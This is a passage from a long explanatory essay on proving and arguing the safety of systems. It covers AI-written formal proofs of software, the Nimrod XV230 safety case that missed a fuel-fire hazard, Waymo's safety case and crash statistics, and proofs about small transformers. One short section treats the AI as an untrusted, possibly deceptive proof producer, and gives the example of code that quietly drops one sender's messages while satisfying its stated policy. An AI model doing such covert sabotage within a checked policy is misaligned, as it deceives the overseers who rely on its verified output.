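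One way to reduce the trusted base is to prove properties of the machine code, as Necula and Lee did. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this reduces it greatly, because the compiler no longer has to be correct and one model of the processor serves for programs in every language. Leip's team applied the approach to x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Keles agrees that the approach helps, but considers the remaining models of the processor and of Linux huge.

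Another reply is that the part people must read can be much shorter than the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on specifications and a processor model totalling about 26,000 lines. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked alone.

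A team of experts could read 26,000 lines, though that is more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. The result covers a test program for one-to-one messaging and not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026), so it does not show that Signal as a whole is secure.

Engineers can also test a specification. Python has no official formal definition, so when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and proved it correct, its specification might have described something slightly different from Python. The team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. That leaves roughly 850 programs with different results. Such a comparison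 cannot prove that a specification is right, but it can catch a formal model that describes the textbook version of a system instead of the system itself. Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same kind of test. They prefer models produced by a fixed translation program over those written by an AI, because correcting one of the program's rules corrects every model that used the rule.

The critics' argument is therefore stronger against some theorems than others. "The program exits normally" is hard to misunderstand, so the main risk in the OSS-Fuzz proofs is in the models of the processor and Linux. seL4's cache crash shows what can go wrong with such models. A theorem about secrecy or a database's behaviour carries more risk because its specification has to describe something complicated.

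Even an inaccurate formal model of a program can help find bugs, because a programmer can check each suspected bug in the real code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had Claude formalise part of the company's software. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes.

### Proving the code and proving the AI

In all these projects, the AI is the untrusted producer in Necula and Lee's scheme. If the checker is sound and the specification and machine model are right, the theorem about libexpat is true even if Claude is unreliable or deceptive. For the same reason, the theorem isn't evidence that Claude is reliable, so the next program it writes needs its own proof.

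An untrustworthy producer can also do harm within the policy. A packet filter could quietly discard every message from one sender and still obey all the rules about memory. A stricter policy can prevent this, but only if the people who write it anticipate the harm.

Some researchers want AI systems to attach similar certificates to their actions, which would require a formal policy for events in the world. For a trained model's own behaviour, there is usually no formal statement to prove. Engineers might one day prove that the software that runs a language model never crashes, whatever a user types. The theorem would hold for a model that gave sound medical advice and for one that recommended fatal doses, because both could run on the same software with different weights.

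## The Nimrod safety case: an argument that missed the hazard

Most claims about safety cannot be proved mathematically. Nobody has a formula for "this oil platform will not burn down", and a proof checker cannot inspect a weld. For such equipment, engineers usually argue for safety in a safety case, a practice that developed in Britain. According to Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, industries have generally adopted safety cases only when forced to, after a major disaster.

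*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the nuclear industry's first formal safety cases to 1965, while Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* starts the history with 1984 regulations on major industrial hazards. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to safety cases for the whole offshore industry. The Clapham Junction rail crash five months later led to safety cases for the railways. Regulations extended the requirement to British military aircraft in September 2002.

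Cullen wanted fixed rules as well as safety cases. Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil in the 1990s, explains in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* why rules alone were not enough. The industry then had many kinds of drilling rig, fixed platform and floating production vessel, and even similar platforms usually differed in design. No regulator could write rules for all of them or keep up with new technology. Each company therefore had to work out what could go wrong on its own installation and persuade the regulator that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable.

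### Claims, strategies and evidence

The usual way of setting out a safety case owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who thought that formal logic described practical arguments badly. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts. In an argument about a fuel pipe, the *data* might be that the pipe held twice its working pressure in a test. The *claim* is that the pipe will not leak in flight, and a *qualifier* such as "probably" shows how strongly the engineer holds it. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, in this case that pipes that pass this test rarely leak at normal pressure. *Backing*, such as the service records of earlier pipes, supports the warrant. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant fails, such as the seals having hardened since the test.

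Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents such arguments as charts. Symbols of different shapes stand for *goals* (claims), *strategies* (ways of dividing a claim into smaller ones), *solutions* (evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. Here is a small made-up safety case for a compartment in which fuel pipes run near a hot-air duct.

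| Part of the chart | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | A fuel fire in the compartment is acceptably unlikely |
| Strategy | A fire needs fuel and something to ignite it, so argue that each is unlikely to be there |
| Sub-claim 1 | Fuel does not collect in the compartment |
| Evidence for 1 | Pressure tests of the pipe joints; ten years of leak reports |
| Sub-claim 2 | No exposed surface is hot enough to ignite fuel |
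| Evidence for 2 | Inspection of the duct's insulation; temperatures measured in flight |

A reviewer can see at once from a GSN chart which claim each piece of evidence supports. But GSN originally had no symbol for a rebuttal, so a chart could be complete without including any reason to doubt the argument.

The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for another Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft, is a real example of a safety case in GSN. In the summary, the Tornado team judged from the charts that it was managing safety as the regulations required, and concluded that the aircraft had a valid safety case for continuing to fly. The unstated warrant is that an aircraft is safe if its managers follow the procedures.

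### Fuel beside a hot duct

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. Over about 20 years, three design decisions put fuel and hot metal in the same compartment, the No. 7 tank dry bay.

| Date | Change | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that crews could restart them in flight | The duct ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes |
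| About 1979 | British Aerospace added a second hot-air duct, for a cooling unit | It added another hot surface, the most probable point of ignition in 2006 |
| About 1989 | British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air | Fuel could overflow and run into the bay |

The ducts could reach about 400 °C. The RAF confirmed to FlightGlobal that flight tests of another version of the Nimrod had identified the risk in the mid-1980s, but that nobody had corrected it at the time on aircraft like XV230. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on a sister aircraft, XV227.

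On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes what followed. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew had a fire warning and a smoke warning. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and the camera operator soon reported flames on the starboard side. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The crew could not have reached the fire, and the bay had no suppression system.

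### Signed off with the hazard still open

XV230's safety case was about 18 months old when the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built the aircraft, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team in charge of the fleet wrote the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

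The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that review and published it as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" when it handed over the safety case. The fire hazard from the hot-air ducts, number H73, was in both groups.

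The engineers had therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230, but nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately concealed from the MOD how much work it had left unfinished, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete. The MOD team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The MOD team then assessed the remaining risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the team, later said that it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

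Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures and apologised.

The people who wrote the case assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet could expect one fire of this kind every 40 years, it would still have about a 67% chance of having none in the 16 years between the installation of the permanent refuelling equipment and the completion of the safety case. Flights before the installation provided little evidence about the equipment, and the RAF had been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s.

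The assumption also led the engineers to search old files for documents showing that the design had met its requirements, instead of looking for dangers. Haddon-Cave compared this to archaeology. An argument that began three decades after the design could not influence where the duct went, but it could still have led the RAF to insulate the duct, fit a fire-suppression system or stop refuelling in the air. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York agreed that it was counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written when the aircraft was new. They thought engineers assessing an old aircraft should identify the hazards and look for where existing controls were inadequate.

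Overstretched managers made these failures more likely. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased demands on the fleet. In 1998 an internal team had warned that shrinking resources threatened the safety of the ageing Nimrods. In the notes of a meeting that year, the team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

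### Confirmation bias and the regulator's job

Nancy Leveson thinks the method itself is partly to blame. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her criticisms. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson's own methods start with the accidents to avoid, as in the spacecraft example. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

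Some of her critics reply that the bias isn't limited to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf didn't suffer badly from it, since they too judge evidence that a manufacturer has collected in its own favour. The later 737 MAX crashes suggest that civil aviation is also prone to it, although a missed hazard doesn't by itself prove confirmation bias. Wilkinson makes a similar point about fixed rules, which amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

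Wilkinson accepts that the bias is real, and relies on a strong regulator to challenge what companies write. He helped to build the British and Australian offshore systems, so he is defending his own work. But the Nimrod case supports him on this point. It had an independent adviser only in name, and one sceptical reader with access to BAE's reports would have found that H73 was unresolved.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, and in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) he called them "invaluable" when used properly. In his review he recommended renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He wanted the armed forces or their regulator, rather than contractors, to write them, with a major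 role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped with the original case, and few there knew it existed.

He was also wary of charts. Some GSN charts he had seen were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort. Kelly, who helped create the notation, described a related problem in 2008. A chart may contain the claim that engineers have acceptably reduced every identified hazard and cite the hazard log as evidence, even though the log's entries are much less reassuring.

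The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. The MOD considered the new name, "risk case", but rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Writing the doubts into the case

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have since developed a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. Authors and reviewers record defeaters (reasons for doubt) in the case itself, and the team must investigate each one. The team can then refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or openly accept a remaining risk. The aim is an *indefeasible* case, which no credible new information would overturn.

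The small example above looks less convincing with defeaters drawn from what the Nimrod investigators found.

| Part of the case | Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim 1: fuel does not collect in the compartment | Fuel may overflow during refuelling in the air | Stop refuelling in the air until tests show where an overflow goes |
| Evidence: ten years of leak reports | Crews may have come to regard small leaks as normal and stopped reporting them | Inspect a sample of aircraft |
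| Strategy: fuel and ignition are each unlikely | A burst hot-air duct could damage the fuel seals and then ignite the fuel | Shield the seals, or shut the duct off automatically when it leaks |

The burst duct is the most damaging of these because it undermines the strategy. If leaks and hot surfaces each occurred on 1 flight in 1,000 and were independent, they would coincide on 1 flight in a million. But if one failure can cause both, the engineers cannot multiply the two figures, however good the evidence for each sub-claim.

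In Assurance 2.0, engineers also ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. In the earlier calculation, a dangerous Nimrod fleet had a 67% chance of 16 years without a fire. A perfectly safe fleet would have had a 100% chance, so the clean record favours safety by a factor of only 1.5. If an inspection of the bay would find exposed hot metal in 19 out of 20 dangerous designs and in no safe ones, a clean inspection would favour safety by a factor of 20.

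Defeaters can't remove the bias completely, because a team that believes in its system may list only the doubts it can easily answer. Writing a doubt down isn't enough either. H73 was in effect an unanswered defeater, and three organisations let the case through while it was still on the list. The method therefore still depends on someone who reads the case and has the power to withhold approval.

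### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that there has been very little research on this question. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replied that she cited no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. The official statistics he pointed to start in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they cannot be used to compare the periods before and after.

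Zotov cites a more favourable estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a company that assesses industrial risks. The company compared the number of North Sea accidents with the number expected from past experience, and put the savings at more than twice the cost of the safety cases. But oil companies and regulators changed many other things after Piper Alpha, and this estimate counts the effects of all those changes as benefits of safety cases.

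A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in a structured way. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review dealt with perceived benefits, and people can believe that an exercise has made them safer when it hasn't.

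Better evidence would be hard to get because disasters are rare. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Over the next 20 years we would expect one disaster instead of two. But if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one or none. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Regulators also tend to impose safety cases on a whole industry at once, so there are no similar companies without them to compare against.

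Researchers have not shown that they can reliably measure the strength of an individual case either. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, examined proposals for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. It found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results. The proposals' inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a study of past cases.

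The method has nevertheless spread to driverless cars and now to language models. Feakins and colleagues observe that two of the founding papers on safety cases for advanced AI justify the method by pointing to its use in older industries.

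## Waymo's driverless cars: a safety case for a largely learned system

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Unlike ACAS X, which advises pilots in rare emergencies, a Waymo car drives itself all the time, mostly with trained models. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the common belief that Waymo still relies on handwritten rules is wrong or at least greatly exaggerated.

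### What the car has learned

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main parts of the driving system. One network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners) and picks out objects. A slower model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this model can prompt the car to turn round even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A third part, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

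A separate run-time monitor then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. Engineers have not proved this monitor safe, though they did prove the backup controller for ACAS X safe. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the monitor as AI-based, and the World Decoder supplies some of the signals it uses. An error in the decoder could therefore affect both the path and the check. Waymo still considers the monitor essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't reload and try again.

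Waymo trains the driving model partly by reinforcement learning, a search that adjusts the model to increase its reward. The car drives in a simulator where other traffic reacts to it, and a model called the Critic evaluates the driving. The Critic also identifies bad driving in recordings from real roads. Waymo then generates better alternatives to that driving, retrains the driving model on them and tests it in the simulator.

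The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Much of the driving model's score comes from another trained model, whereas the score in Thompson's circuit experiment was a voltage reading. Waymo says the Critic stops the driving model from "grading its own homework", but the two models are closely related. Safety engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when several parts fail in the same way at the same time (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). If the foundation model represents some kind of lane closure badly, the car may mishandle it, the simulator may never produce it and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Complaints from riders and other road users are a useful check because they don't come from the same model.

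The simulator also has to resemble real roads. Waabi, a competitor, compares how its system drives in matched real and simulated tests, and reports 99.7% realism. Waymo relies on internal benchmarks, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, wants companies to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators use simulated driving tests. A safety case that relies on simulation needs that proof, though Urtasun has a commercial interest in calling for it.

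### Standards for cars that learn

Two older standards cover different hazards of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed, for example when a working camera's software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components, including the data used to train and test them.

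UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case covering the whole autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address but lets the developer choose the form of the argument, and it does not require the product to pass a road test.

For the learned component itself, researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It builds an argument alongside the component, starting from the hazards of the whole vehicle. Take a made-up pedestrian detector:

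1. The hazard is hitting someone on a crossing. At 30 mph, a car that reacts in half a second needs about 20 metres to stop, so the engineers require the detector to find pedestrians at least 30 metres away.
2. They turn this into requirements for the data. The images must include people at the relevant distances, in the dark, in rain, in wheelchairs and half hidden by parked cars.
3. They justify the type of model and the way they trained it.
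4. They test the model on images that its developers have not seen.
5. They show that it still meets the requirement in the car, with the real camera and computer.

Each step adds claims and evidence to the safety case, so a reviewer can challenge the data as well as the final score. The score alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of video frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in four consecutive frames only once in 160,000 times. But someone in a dark coat at night is hard to see in all four frames, so four misses in a row are more likely than that.

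AMLAS suits models with one stated purpose, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way. Waymo has been moving away from such models. It found that separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became unmaintainable at scale, and it replaced them with a few large ones. Its foundation model still outputs a list of objects and a description of the road, along with internal signals that people can't read. Engineers can therefore check whether it detected a pedestrian, which would be harder with a model that turned camera images directly into steering commands.

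### How Waymo argues that its taxis are safe

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the structure of Waymo's case. The top claim is that the taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. The case covers the whole service, including the staff who advise the cars remotely. Waymo divides the hazards into three groups: those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors; those that arise from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those that arise from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

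For each method of assessing these hazards, Waymo argues in the safety case that the pass mark is reasonable and that there is credible evidence that the car meets it. In one method, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, and the car has to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. This test doesn't cover conflicts that the car starts, or driving with a faulty part, so other methods have to cover those.

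Waymo sets out the arguments in tables instead of GSN charts. Besides the argument and evidence, each table has a column for limitations and one for counter-arguments. Favarò and colleagues added these two columns because of Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Waymo also assigned the writing of the case to people outside the teams that run the tests.

Before each software release, Waymo applies 12 criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe. These are half of them:

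| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | The causes of each hazard, how likely they are and the worst plausible harm |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts, compared with the attentive human model |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Cars that stop, get stranded or drive too slowly, especially near fast roads |
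| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often cars break important rules |
| Field safety | Problems found after release, with the option of suspending the service |

When a release passes, Waymo's Safety Board can limit the weather and roads it may drive in, its total mileage and the share of that mileage in each city. Waymo then rolls out the new software to its fleet in stages while staff compare its performance with the predictions.

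Waymo's safety case is designed to be more self-critical than the Nimrod's, but outsiders can't tell how well the company carries out that design. The 2023 paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine all the risks into a single number, so the final decision is a matter of judgement. The reviewers they describe all work for Waymo. Outside auditors have examined the company's remote assistance, but that is only one part of the service.

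### How many miles would be enough?

If an event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without the event can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that

λ < 3/n

This is the rule behind the earlier figure of 3,000 runs. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would need

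3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% better than people, when they really were, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

Big improvements are easier to demonstrate than small ones. A fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would average 0.3 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have a 74% chance of having none over that distance. Demonstrating an improvement also takes much less driving for common events than for rare ones, which is why Waymo can say a lot about injuries and little about deaths.

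Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far beyond this. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that even a single billion-hour test would last 114,000 years. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, so engineers could not avoid this testing by running several programs and taking a vote. They would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

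Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose we start with no idea of the failure rate λ and treat every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is t e^(−λt), and the chance of another t hours without one is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

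A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Expecting it to run for a billion hours requires reasons beyond the test, such as a proof or a very simple design. Such reasons are hard to find for a large trained model.

The 3 billion hours needed to support aviation's target would be 75 billion miles at 25 mph. Human drivers fall far short of that target. At the same speed, their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours. A driverless car can therefore be much safer than human drivers even if no one can show that it meets aviation's target.

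### The record up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. By the same calculation, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, three instead of about 58.

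The mileage is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock's simplest test requires, but Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance too short. Even if no one had died, these miles would show only that the death rate was probably no higher than the national average. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the simulation is.

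Crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo made several adjustments so that the two sets of figures would match:

- It counted only passenger vehicles, in the counties where it operates, and left out freeways.
- It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.
- It raised the human injury figures because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.
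- It counted vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Counting crashes would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

An error in the human benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole reduction in injury crashes. The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest part to question, since the share that goes unreported may vary between cities, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and that comparison needs no such correction. Even if the human injury rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

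The reduction varies a good deal between types of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 |

The figures include crashes that other people caused. Even a well-driven car can't always avoid being hit from behind, which may be why crashes of that kind fell least.

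Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for making independent research possible, but that doesn't confirm the result. The reinsurance company Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million Waymo miles than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on that research.

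Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the main author of the original UL 4600, raises a more basic objection in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), which is that beating human drivers on average is not enough. A fleet could do so while moving risk from passengers to pedestrians, or while driving negligently in particular situations. Waymo's pedestrian figures are a good answer to the worry about shifted risk, but the worry about negligent driving became harder to dismiss in November 2026.

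### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The order covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

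Days later, Waymo stopped all driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt that year. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

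None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers ordinary streets. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so they would not have counted as injury crashes on any road. But a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may kill a road worker, and that risk should be measured without waiting for a death.

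An average crash rate can hide even a situation that the car always gets wrong. Suppose such a situation arises once every million miles, and a tenth of the car's mistakes in it injure someone. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's 0.67, and the total would still be far below the human benchmark of 3.77. Few people would notice the reduction from that benchmark slipping from 82% to 80%, but someone working beside the road would care much more about that situation than about the average.

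Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, had a similar experience in 2023. In September, the company reported fewer collisions per mile than human ride-hail drivers. The next month, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Waymo's criteria are meant to catch such problems before anyone gets hurt. They cover traffic rules, situations that could cause severe injuries and monitoring after release, and they allow the company to suspend part of the service. Construction zones are a foreseeable hazard, and in August 2026 Waymo had written that its models help the car interpret a police officer's hand signals and deal with sudden detours. Without seeing the safety case, outsiders can't tell whether the tests included too few closures like these, the checking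 layer failed to recognise them, or Waymo knew of the problem and judged the risk acceptable. The regulator acted before Waymo halted freeway trips across the country.

### New software, new roads

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because dividing the data by version would leave too little to analyse for each one, and recent versions account for most of the distance. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the next release, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in situations where the engineers intended no change.

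If a new release had twice the old rate of injury crashes, we would expect 1.3 in its first million miles instead of 0.7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After 10 million miles we would expect 13 instead of seven, and the old software would have only about a 2% chance of having at least that many. A release as bad as the average human driver would be easier to spot, with about four injury crashes in the first million miles. Staged release therefore protects the public well against a disastrous update, but less well against one that is moderately worse.

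This method can't work for deaths because they are too rare. At the human drivers' rate, we would expect 0.1 deaths in 10 million miles, and Waymo may replace a release long before it has driven 275 million miles. The company therefore also uses data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant. Using that data requires an argument that the new software behaves like the old in the ways that matter, which simulation can help to test. McDermid and colleagues point out that in traditional safety engineering, updates get less scrutiny than the original design. That is risky when an update means retraining the model that drives the car.

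A new city raises the same problem even if the software doesn't change. The cities in Waymo's comparison have almost no snow, so their record is weak evidence of how the cars would handle a winter in Minneapolis. The injury rate for human drivers also varies across Waymo's operating areas, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo can begin with a small mileage limit in a new city and raise it as evidence accumulates. The freeway incidents suggest that the company should also count near misses and broken rules from the start, since a fault may not show up in injury data for millions of miles.

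## Small transformers and guaranteed safe AI: attempts to prove properties of trained models

Waymo learns about new software partly by watching it drive, and some dangerous situations may not arise for millions of miles. A proof about the trained model could cover them in advance. Verifiers for small ReLU networks divide each network into linear cases and make little use of what it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out how a network does its job and used that to shorten the proof. They relied on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. They chose transformers small enough to also test on every possible input, and compared the results.

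### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers aimed to prove, for each network, that its accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion inputs.

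To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied one of the networks. A transformer uses *attention* to decide how much each item in its input contributes to the output. These networks have a single attention step, so the researchers could separate three parts. The first sets the attention weights, the second converts the attended numbers into scores for the 64 possible answers, and the third is a direct path from the last number to the scores, which has little effect. Larger numbers get more attention, and the network copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so for 20, 50, 49 and 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention, the 49 gets 23% and the other two get almost none. Measurements on the other 150 networks showed the same mechanism.

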